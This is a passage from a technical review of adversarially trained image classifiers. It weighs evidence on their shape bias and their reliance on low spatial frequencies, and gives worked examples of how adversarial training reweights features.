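| Texture | Smooth surfaces but keep edges | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Colour | Convert to greyscale | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but lost most of its accuracy when small patches were out of place. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape, meaning parts and short stretches of contour. A separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave the same ordering in 88% of them.

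However, the comparison is uneven. Burgert and colleagues found, with almost the same settings, that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A model might well lose more accuracy from the shuffle even if it depended on both cues equally. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges between patches.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the texture-bias account with a much simpler experiment. He trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, a task they could solve using either shape or texture. When he swapped the textures, the networks mostly classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the cue-conflict and cue-removal tests agreed. However, the task used 28-pixel images and only two classes, so it is far simpler than ImageNet.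 Kayyam's further claim that the bias lies in the architecture is hard to reconcile with how much adversarial training changes a ResNet-50's choices without changing its architecture.

Evidence from real photographs is less direct. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) found accuracy gaps of up to 66% between photographs with the texture that a model most associates with their class and photographs with other textures. But they labelled each photograph's texture by comparing the model's output with its outputs on texture images, so a photograph that the model classifies correctly is more likely to be labelled with the texture associated with its class. People picked the same texture in 61% of cases, against 25% by chance, so the labels do capture something visible.

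These results suggest that a standard ResNet-50 uses both surface texture and small pieces of shape, and tends to rely on texture when the two conflict. Robust models would then be relying less on fine surface detail, rather than learning to use shape in a way that standard models don't.

Burgert and colleagues did not test adversarially trained models. The patch-scrambling experiments described earlier used much the same manipulation, and robust models lost more accuracy in them than standard ones did. People lost only about a quarter of their accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, so greater dependence on shape, in this sense, makes a model less like a person.

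### Choosing shape and recognising it

Despite these criticisms, adversarial training does shift models' preference from texture toward shape. When shape and texture conflict, robust models give more shape answers and fewer texture answers than standard models, and the difference grows when the models can choose from all the labels. Robust models also do better on repainted and saturated photographs, where no conflicting texture class is present, which is further evidence that they depend less on the original texture.

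The evidence that adversarially trained models recognise shape better is mixed. Gavrikov and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on images with little or no texture. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 raised accuracy on silhouettes from 48% to 61%, but barely changed it on edge drawings (24% to 26%) and slightly lowered it on sketches (61% to 59%). Kim and colleagues found no gain on REFINED-BIAS, perhaps partly because its white contours on black are closer to edge drawings than to filled silhouettes. Adversarial training may help models recognise the broad outline of a solid object but do little for line drawings. It also doesn't seem to help them put an object's parts together. Doshi and colleagues found that shape bias rose with the perturbation budget while their score for configural shape stayed flat.

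## Do robust models rely on low frequencies, and are these the ones people use?

Robust models depend more on low spatial frequencies than standard models do, and several kinds of measurement support this. People, however, seem to depend most on middle frequencies. Researchers have measured which frequencies an attack alters, which of two images a model recognises when their frequencies are mixed, which frequencies single units respond to, and which frequencies of noise prevent recognition. The noise results seem at first to contradict the others.

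### The frequencies that attacks alter

An adversary that can change an image only slightly should concentrate its changes at the frequencies where the model is most sensitive. The Fourier transform of a successful perturbation therefore roughly shows which frequencies those are. Yin and colleagues ran PGD attacks on a standard and a robust model, subtracted the original image from each successful adversarial image, and averaged the spectra of the differences. Perturbations against the standard model were about equally strong at every frequency, so they contained far more fine detail than natural images do. Those against the robust model were strongest at low frequencies, much like natural images.

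Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, reduced each spectrum to its half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lies. They express it as a fraction of the sampling rate, so 0.5 corresponds to stripes that alternate with every pixel. A perturbation with equal power at all frequencies would have a half-power frequency of about 0.40, because a circle of that radius covers half of the square that contains all the possible frequencies (π × 0.40² ≈ 0.5). A higher value means that the attack favours fine detail.

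In a comparison of six standard and seven adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, all the robust models had lower half-power frequencies than the standard ones. Models with lower half-power frequencies also took larger perturbations to fool. The same relationship held among nine ImageNet models, two of them adversarially trained.

Yin and colleagues warn that these spectra depend on how the attack constructs its perturbations. They used an attack with a fixed budget, while Li and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. Both found the same shift, which makes it less likely that the attack method caused it.

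Yin and colleagues also tested sensitivity without an attack by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recording the errors. The standard model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The robust model was much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. With stronger noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the robust model's error rate was more than twice the standard model's. Because standard models are vulnerable at fairly low frequencies as well as high ones, deleting fine detail from the input is a poor defence against an adversary.

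All of these tests measure what disturbs a model, which is related to but different from what the model uses to recognise an undamaged image.

### Mixing the frequencies of two images

Li and colleagues tested use more directly with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They start with a mask, M, that separates the frequencies at a chosen mixing frequency:

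M(f) = 1 if f ≤ the mixing frequency, and 0 otherwise

hybrid spectrum = M × (spectrum of image A) + (1 − M) × (spectrum of image B)

An inverse Fourier transform turns the result back into a picture. If A shows a dog, B shows a truck, and the mixing frequency is 5 cycles per image, the hybrid has the dog's broad patches of light and dark, overlaid with the truck's edges and fine detail. Raising the mixing frequency adds more of the dog and removes more of the truck, so at some point a model's answer switches from "truck" to "dog". The reversal frequency is the mixing frequency at which the two answers are equally likely. A model with a low reversal frequency answers "dog" even when only a little coarse structure comes from the dog and everything finer comes from the truck.

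On CIFAR-10, all the adversarially trained models had lower reversal frequencies than the standard models, and so did the two on ImageNet. Li and colleagues show those results as graphs. They give exact values for a different kind of model, which learned to classify images while also matching recordings from the visual cortex of mice or monkeys. This makes a network somewhat harder to attack, although it never trains on adversarial images. Converted to cycles per image, the values are:

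| Model | Image width | Reversal frequency | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 32 pixels | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18, matched to mouse recordings | 32 pixels | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| VGG-19, standard | 64 pixels | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| VGG-19, matched to monkey recordings | 64 pixels | 12.0 | 19.6 |

The mouse recordings had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues point out that mice have blurry vision, with a typical mouse neuron preferring about 2.7 cycles per image for the pictures used in the recordings, compared with about 16.3 for a typical monkey neuron. Making a model more like the brain of a monkey, whose eyesight is closer to ours, therefore shifts it much less towards low frequencies.

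As with shape bias, a change in the reversal frequency may mean only that a model has become worse at using one of the two cues, in this case fine detail. Li and colleagues also didn't give the test to people, so there is no human reversal frequency to compare with.

### Removing the fine detail

A simpler approach is to remove high frequencies and see whether the model still gives the right answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, did this with standard and robust versions of 14 ImageNet architectures. For each photograph that a model classified correctly, they found the narrowest low-pass filter that left the answer correct, and averaged the widths. The robust version of every architecture had a lower average than the standard one. The average fell from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B, a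 vision transformer. For XCiT-L, another transformer, it fell only from 28.6 to 25.7.

Some of this difference may come from testing each model on a different set of photographs, as in Zhang and Zhu's scrambling test. The standard ResNet-50 classified 75.9% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 66.1% for Liu and colleagues' robust one, and the extra photographs it classified correctly may need fine detail.

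In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) found that a robust ResNet-20 hardly needs high frequencies to classify CIFAR-10 images. Discarding the high-frequency three quarters of the components lowered its accuracy only from 76.7% to 74.2%. They didn't test a standard ResNet-20 on images filtered the same way, so the result doesn't show how much of this tolerance comes from adversarial training.

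### What single units respond to

A network's behaviour could shift towards low frequencies because its early filters change, or because later layers use the same filters differently. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) examined the early filters using a method from neuroscience, in which an experimenter shows an animal striped patches and records which stripe width makes a neuron respond most.

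For each network, they chose the layer that best predicted recordings from 166 neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They presented striped patches at ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten stripe positions, and recorded the frequency that produced each unit's strongest response as its preference. They then compared the distribution of preferences with published measurements from macaque V1. Their similarity score depends on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and a higher score means a closer match.

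| Network | Standard | Robust | Budget of the robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.763 ± 0.033 | 0.817 ± 0.032 | ℓ2, 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.771 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.036 | ℓ∞, 0.5/255 |

The ± values are standard deviations over 1,000 repetitions of the simulated experiment. The gain is about one and a half standard deviations for ResNet-50 but only half a standard deviation for ResNet-18, though ResNet-18's budget was also tiny. Across 40 networks, including 14 that used some form of adversarial training, the correlation between the score and accuracy under attack was 0.54.

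The robust networks had more units that preferred about 3 cycles per degree of visual angle. Kong and colleagues assumed that an image spans 6.4 degrees, so this is about 19 cycles per image, which is a middle frequency rather than a very low one. Both kinds of network still had many units that preferred the highest frequency tested, 56 cycles per image, whereas few macaque neurons prefer a frequency that high. Adversarial training brought the distribution of preferred frequencies only a little closer to that of macaque neurons.

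Kong and colleagues also examined how a layer's activity varies from image to image. They split this variation into components ordered from largest to smallest, with the smaller ones mostly reflecting fine image features. In V1, the size of the nth component is roughly proportional to 1/n. Component size falls more slowly in networks, so more of their variation reflects fine features. The falloff in robust networks was slightly closer to V1's, and these networks also predicted the responses of individual V1 neurons better.

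These results concern V1, an early stage of processing that serves all of vision, including reading and judging textures, and has neurons tuned to a wide range of frequencies. A network could match V1 closely and still recognise objects from different frequencies than people do, so researchers have to test people on a recognition task to find out which frequencies they use.

### The band that people use

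Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave 14 people and 76 networks the same recognition task. They added noise to one band of frequencies at a time and measured how much noise it took to prevent recognition. The more an observer relies on a band, the less noise it should take.

1. Convert ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduce their contrast to 20%, so that adding noise doesn't push pixels beyond black or white.
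2. Add noise confined to one of seven bands, each one octave wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image.
3. Ask the observer to choose among 16 everyday classes, with no time limit for people.
4. For each band, find the noise strength at which accuracy drops to 50%.
5. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. Its width at half height is the observer's bandwidth, and its peak is the frequency at which noise does the most damage.

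The noise had the same total power in each of the seven bands, which is a fair way to compare them. Under the 1/f² rule of thumb, a natural image also has about the same power in each octave, because each octave contains four times as many wave patterns as the one below it, each with about a quarter of the power. The noise is therefore about equally strong relative to the image in every band.

People were sensitive to noise in a band 1.00 octave wide, centred at 39.6 cycles per image and running from about 28 to 56. Noise elsewhere barely affected them, even at the low frequencies that carry the coarse layout. Earlier experiments found a similar bandwidth for letters and striped patterns. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from a curve fitted to everyone's average results, and fitting each person separately gives 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves. Each band of noise is also an octave wide, so the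 method couldn't have resolved a much narrower human band.

The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for a robust ResNet-50. According to the fitted values in the paper's supplement, the standard ResNet-50 has a bandwidth of 4.0 octaves and a centre of 39 cycles per image, almost exactly the human centre. Its band extends from about 10 cycles per image to the finest detail an image can hold. Noise therefore harms this network and people most at about the same frequency, but the range of frequencies at which it does harm is different.

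Subramanian and colleagues found no network with a bandwidth as narrow as people's. In *VFA*, Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on more than 1,200 models and found that a version of BEiT-v2, a large vision transformer, matched the human curve. Bandwidth tended to be narrower in larger models and in those trained on larger datasets.

These results make "low frequency" a poor description of human object recognition. The human band, 28 to 56 cycles, lies well above the lowest frequencies and above everything in a CIFAR-10 image, which can hold at most 16 cycles along a row. People can still recognise most CIFAR-10 images, so they don't strictly need this band, but they seem to depend on it when a larger image offers the full range. Because CIFAR-10 images don't contain the human band, experiments on them can't show whether robust models have moved towards it or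 past it.

### Why noise can disturb a robust model across a wide band

Subramanian and colleagues tested a series of ResNet-50s with ℓ2 budgets from 0 upwards, and report that adversarial training widens the band further. The fitted values in the supplement give the following for the smaller budgets:

| ℓ2 budget | Bandwidth (octaves) | Centre (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 39 |
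| 0.03 | 3.9 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 30 |
| People | 1.0 | 40 |

The increase is uneven, and the figures don't all agree with the main text, which gives the widest band as 5.98 octaves, for a budget of 1. The supplement lists the models with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 as untestable because they classified fewer than half of the low-contrast images correctly even without noise. The evidence for widening therefore comes from models trained with small budgets, while most of the evidence on shape bias comes from models with a budget of about 3. The measurements are also coarse, because noise came in only four strengths, and quite different networks ended up with identical curves. For example, DenseNet-121, a standard CNN, has the same fitted values as the ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.01.

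A wider band still seems to conflict with the other experiments. If robust models don't use high frequencies, noise should disturb them over a narrower range of frequencies.

The conflict goes away once we separate how a model weights different frequencies from how much noise it can tolerate overall. Suppose, as a simplification, that noise weakens the correct answer by its strength times the weight the model gives to that band, and that the model fails once the total exceeds a safety margin. Here are two invented models:

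| | Margin | Weights (low, middle, high) | Noise needed to cause failure (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 12 | 1, 2, 3 | 12, 6, 4 |
| Robust model | 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1.5, 3 |

The robust model gives most weight to low frequencies, so it would have the lower reversal frequency in a hybrid test. But if the strongest noise in the experiment is 5, the standard model fails in only one band, while the robust model fails in all three. The robust model's measured band is wider because it has less margin in every band.

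Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Subramanian and colleagues' test uses a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, and the models with the largest budgets were already below it without noise. A model that starts just above the threshold will cross it with a little noise in almost any band. The more robust networks were also more sensitive at the peak of their curves, as we would expect if their margins were smaller. In Yin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the robust model classified 87% of clean images correctly, against 96% for the standard one. It had plenty of margin, and its tolerance of high-frequency noise was easy to see.

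One result counts against this explanation. When Subramanian and colleagues set each network's threshold relative to its own accuracy without noise, they got very similar bands. However, they tried this on only some of the networks and don't report a separate result for the robust ones.

They say their findings agree with those of Li and colleagues, because the networks' bands centre on low frequencies and adversarial training expands the bands. I don't think the fitted values show that the bands centre on low frequencies. The centres in the table above are between 28 and 39 cycles per image, inside the human band, and don't move steadily in either direction as the budget grows.

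Adding noise to a frequency band can also give different results from removing the band, even for the same observer, as earlier experiments with people showed. If a filter removes one band, the observer may be able to switch to another. Noise leaves the band in place but makes it misleading, and an observer who can't ignore the noisy band will make mistakes even if the other bands contain enough information.

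### Bandwidth and shape bias

Across all 76 networks, those with narrower bands had a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. People had the narrowest band and the highest shape bias, consistent with this pattern.

The link between a narrower frequency band and a stronger shape bias doesn't hold under adversarial training. Geirhos and colleagues and several later studies found that shape bias rises as the perturbation budget grows. But the band of frequencies the network uses also gets wider, which shouldn't happen if a narrow band were what made a network prefer shape.

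The pattern across networks probably comes from something else that affects both scores. Many of the shape-biased networks in the study were vision transformers or very large CNNs, often trained on far more data than ImageNet. The results of Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues suggest that larger networks and more training data narrow the band. If they also raise shape bias, the two scores will be correlated across networks even though neither causes the other. Adversarial training changes neither the network's size nor the original photographs, so it can raise shape bias without narrowing the band.

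Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band towards the human one might make it more robust. But among their own adversarially trained networks, those with wider bands withstood attacks better. This correlation appeared under a very strong attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), and was no longer significant at a more usual budget of 4/255. They attribute this to the weaker attack, which even lightly trained models could resist.

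Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with ResNet-18s trained to match human brain recordings, which makes the networks harder to attack. They then divided the spectra of successful attacks into octaves and found a pattern that a simple split into low and high frequencies would have missed. The more robust networks had a larger share of attack power in the human band, from 28 to 56 cycles (rank correlation 0.98), and below 3.5 cycles (0.87), but a smaller share between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67) and above 56 cycles (−0.81).

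They then tried to produce the same robustness by training new networks to rely on particular bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the wave patterns outside the chosen band but kept their strength, so that only the chosen band still carried recognisable structure. The networks came to rely more on that band. Steering them towards the human band made them easier to attack, more so at 50% than at 30%. Steering them towards low frequencies helped slightly or not at all, although it changed their frequency reliance far more than the brain recordings had. Steering them towards both bands reduced robustness.

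Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations, and only a small part of what makes those networks robust. They didn't test adversarially trained networks, where the relationship could differ. But their results show that a near-perfect correlation between robustness and reliance on a frequency band is weak evidence that one causes the other.

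## Why would adversarial training favour low frequencies?

Adversarial training probably favours low frequencies because the adversary has the same budget at every frequency, while the patterns in photographs are much weaker at high frequencies. A change that hardly affects coarse structure can overwhelm or reverse fine detail, so a model trained against such changes learns to give fine detail less weight. This argument is exact for simple linear classifiers, but for deep networks it rests on experiments, some of which don't fit its simplest version.

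### Robust and non-robust features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the basic argument with an invented task. Every example has a label, +1 or −1, and a long list of numbers. One number is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

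With 10,000 weak numbers and η = 0.03, the average of the weak numbers has the right sign 99.87% of the time, so a standard classifier does best by relying on it. But an adversary that can change every number by 0.06 can move each weak mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time, while the strong number hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on their task, any classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered examples can be right on at most 19% under attack.

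Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s showed something similar. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines the distinction formally. A feature is any function f that maps an image x to a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The label y is again +1 or −1.

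- A feature is **useful** if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is **robust** if that average stays above zero even after an adversary changes every image, within the budget, to make y × f(x + δ) as small as possible.
- A useful feature is **non-robust** if the adversary can destroy or reverse its link with the label.

Standard training rewards a feature only for being useful. Adversarial training also penalises reliance on features that the adversary can reverse.

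Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features by altering each training image very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelling it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A fresh network trained on these CIFAR-10 images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harsher version, every dog received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, when guessing would give 10%. The invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

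The team also did the reverse, starting from an unrelated photograph and adjusting its pixels until a robust model's last hidden layer responded as it did to a target image. This keeps the features the robust model uses and makes the rest uninformative. A network trained in the ordinary way on such images had substantial resistance to attacks, whereas one trained on images built in the same way from a standard model had almost none.

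Non-robust features may not explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular network's weights. The definitions also don't mention frequency, so linking them to it requires asking which features a small change can reverse.

### What an attack costs a linear classifier

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, the weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset b. Its margin on an example with label y = ±1 is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the adversary chooses δ to make this change as negative as possible.

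By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·δ can't exceed the length of w times the length of δ. Under an ℓ2 budget, the length of δ is at most ε, so the most the adversary can take away is ε‖w‖₂:

worst margin under ℓ2 = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₂

The adversary achieves this by pointing the whole perturbation directly against the weights: δ = −yεw / ‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, as in the one-step attack, and takes away ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights:

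worst margin under ℓ∞ = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

With weights 3 and 4 and ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 adversary reduces the margin by 0.5 and the ℓ∞ adversary reduces it by 0.7. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves the general rule for other norms.

The loss of margin depends on the weights and not on the image. The same weight therefore loses as much margin on a faint feature as on a strong one, but it gains much less. To gain an average margin of 1 from a feature with a mean of 2, a classifier needs a weight of 0.5, which by itself reduces the margin by 0.5ε. For a feature with a mean of 0.2, it needs a weight of 5, which reduces the margin by 5ε.

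This resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the margin, inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier measures two independent features of each image, one at a low frequency and one at a high frequency. Each feature is normally distributed, with a positive mean for one class and a negative mean of the same size for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of each feature.

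| | Low-frequency feature | High-frequency feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (times the label) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2 | 0.05 |
| Correct on unaltered images | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Correct after a shift of 0.3 | 80% | 2% |

Without an adversary, the high-frequency feature predicts the label much better than the low-frequency one. Its mean is small but four spreads from zero, while the low-frequency mean is only one spread from zero. An adversarial shift of 0.3 against the label only lowers the low-frequency mean from 2 to 1.7, but it moves the high-frequency mean from 0.2 to −0.1, which is two spreads on the wrong side of zero.

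A classifier can also combine the two features. For ordinary images, the best weight for each feature is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 0.5 for the low frequency and 80 for the high one. That classifier is right on more than 99.9% of unaltered images, but on only about 4% when an adversary can add a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.3 across the two features. Against this adversary, the best high-frequency weight falls from 160 times the low-frequency weight to about 0.9 times, which gives 86% accuracy on unaltered images and 81% under attack. It stays above zero because a little weight on the high-frequency feature still adds more margin than it lets the adversary remove.

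Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general result for two normally distributed classes. With a small enough ℓ2 budget, adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates the variances. A direction with true variance v ends up with

learned variance = v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c grows with the budget. With c = 0.1, the low-frequency variance in the example rises from 4 to 4.2, while the high-frequency variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.117, about 47 times its true value. The model behaves as if the fine detail were far noisier than it is.

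### From the example to photographs

The adversary's budget doesn't favour any frequency. With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 budget allows waves of the same amplitude at any frequency. An ℓ∞ budget is similar, since a wave of any frequency is within the limit if it changes no pixel by more than ε.

In photographs, low-frequency patterns are usually stronger than high-frequency ones. As a rule of thumb, power falls as 1/f², so the strength of a wave pattern falls as 1/f, and a pattern with 64 cycles is typically one sixteenth as strong as a pattern with 4. A perturbation that changes the 4-cycle pattern by 5% could therefore change the 64-cycle pattern by 80% if it were of the same size at that frequency.

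A pattern that is faint in every photograph can't provide a strong class signal, because its average for cats can't differ much from its average for dogs. A strong low-frequency pattern doesn't necessarily provide one either, since it may reflect only the lighting or the background.

The example simplifies by treating each frequency as one feature. There are far more patterns at high frequencies, and under the same rule every octave has about the same total power, so a feature that pooled a whole octave of fine detail might not be fragile. A deep network may be able to build such a feature, but a linear classifier can't easily do so. Hairs and blades of grass fall in different places in each photograph, so they largely cancel out in the class average.

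The two features in the example are also independent, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that occur together with robust ones, as parts of the same visible structure. For instance, the sharp edge of an outline needs both low and high frequencies, so a network can't turn down its response to the high ones without also affecting how it detects edges.

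### Smoother filters and simpler units

If the argument carries over to deep networks, their filters should become smoother. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen and colleagues measured each filter's smoothness by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. A smooth filter blocks fine detail. For example, on stripes that alternate between +1 and −1, a filter that adds two neighbouring pixels gives 0, whereas one that subtracts one pixel from the other gives 2.

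| Network | Mean total variation, standard | Mean total variation, robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.2 | 63.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.5 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 20.0 |

The filters became much smoother in AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the average roughness of ResNet-50's filters rose slightly. That average may be a poor guide for ResNet-50, because many of its filters cover only one pixel and have no neighbouring weights to compare. Still, the robust ResNet-50 had the highest shape bias of the three, so shape bias doesn't require a large drop in average roughness.

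Chen and colleagues then added mild random noise to photographs and checked how much of it passed through AlexNet's first layer. The noise made the layer's output visibly rougher in the standard network but hardly changed its roughness in the robust network, even though that network had never been trained on random noise. Huang and colleagues also found that a robust network for CIFAR-10 had smoother first-layer filters, with less high-frequency content.

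To study later layers, Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, a method that compares where a unit is active with where annotators have marked some 1,400 concepts, such as "dog", "striped" or "red". Each unit gets the label of the concept it matches best. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 13 fewer cat detectors, but 40 more sky detectors. The average unit also matched fewer concepts, 22.4 instead of 26.1.

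It seems odd that networks with more texture detectors choose texture less often. To investigate, Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and counted how many cue-conflict answers changed. Switching off a "texture" unit changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers in the standard AlexNet, but about as many of each in the robust one. A unit labelled "striped" may respond to parallel edges, which help identify outlines as well as surfaces.

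These changes also occur without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained only on restyled images, with a shape bias of 81%, also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard network. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs restored both its texture bias and its object detectors. The simpler units therefore seem to accompany a loss of reliance on natural texture, whatever causes it. Chen and colleagues suggest that units responding to fewer kinds of input give an adversary fewer ways to mislead the network, but they didn't test this by changing the units directly.

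### From low frequencies to shape

Gavrikov and colleagues extend the frequency argument to shape bias. Textures are local and consist mostly of middle and high frequencies, so attacks on a standard model can work by altering those frequencies slightly. Adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to them and more dependent on lower frequencies, which carry global structure. A cue-conflict image contains both texture and global structure, and its spectrum is close to that of an ordinary photograph. The robust model relies on the lower frequencies, so it classifies the image by shape.

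Their own results on filtered images fit part of this account. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on high-pass images from 33.7% to 26.2% and raised its accuracy on low-pass images only from 39.0% to 40.3%. In XCiT-S12, the transformer, accuracy fell on both, from 69.8% to 37.0% on high-pass images and from 46.7% to 39.8% on low-pass images. As in the worked example, the models mainly lost fine detail rather than making better use of coarse structure.

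Gavrikov and colleagues say that frequency doesn't explain everything. Under the frequency account, robust models should do better when a painting's style replaces the natural texture. After adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, ResNet-50's accuracy on such images rose from 34.4% to 43.3%, but XCiT-S12's fell from 57.8% to 48.8%. Both networks were tested on the same images, and therefore the same spectra, so the difference must come from the models.

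Relying on low frequencies also does not necessarily imply relying on shape. A blurred photograph keeps an object's rough position and proportions, but it also keeps broad patches of colour and the background. A line drawing shows shape with very little low-frequency content. This may be why robust models give more shape answers on cue-conflict images but do hardly any better on line drawings.

### The dataset matters

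Several papers describe reliance on low frequencies as a general property of adversarially trained models. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) states that standard models rely more on high frequencies and robust models more on low ones. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, argue that this shift occurs because adversarial perturbations are concentrated at high frequencies, and that it makes robust models neglect useful detail.

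Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) object in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the rule comes largely from CIFAR-10. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output, before and after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the most influential frequencies shifted from high to low, as the rule predicts. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, low to middle frequencies already had the most effect in the standard models, and adversarial training only concentrated that effect further. The pattern was the same with another architecture, smaller images and an ℓ2 attack.

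Another of their experiments suggests why CIFAR-10 is different. They trained networks on images missing a random 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum, then tested them on intact images. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Evidently, CIFAR-10 networks can classify images from the finer detail, while ImageNet networks need the coarser components.

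Maiya and colleagues define "low" broadly, though. They divide the spectrum into the 64 patterns of an 8 × 8 block of pixels. The slowest wave in such a block repeats every 16 pixels, or 14 times across a 224-pixel image, so their low half includes frequencies that other studies count as middle ones. Their results are compatible with the further shift towards coarse structure that other experiments have measured in ImageNet models, but not with the claim that adversarial training always moves a model from high frequencies to low.

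This is a problem for explanations that require attacks to be high-frequency. The budget argument requires only that some useful features be small compared with ε, and the data determine which frequencies those are. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) tested the role of the data directly by reversing the spectrum of every CIFAR-10 image, swapping low and high frequencies, and then adversarially training a network on the result. The perturbations found during training also reversed, staying at high frequencies throughout with hardly anything at low ones. This shouldn't have happened if adversarial training favoured low frequencies regardless of the data.

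The frequencies of adversarial perturbations also depend on the model, as *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found. The best attack on a linear classifier follows its weights. In the worked example, an attack on the standard classifier therefore puts nearly all its power into the high-frequency feature, while an attack on the robust one puts only 44% there, even though the data are the same. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) identifies architecture as a further cause. It also reports that perturbations against standard networks contain mostly low frequencies early in training and shift towards higher ones as training continues.

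The effect of adversarial training also depends on which frequencies the adversary perturbs. Maiya and colleagues trained networks against perturbations that favoured either the low or the high half of the spectrum. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, moving the emphasis towards low frequencies generally made the models more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, although robustness on ImageNet dropped sharply when almost all the emphasis was on the low half. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, presumably because the models were no longer protected at the high frequencies that matter on that dataset.

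### Position matters as well as frequency

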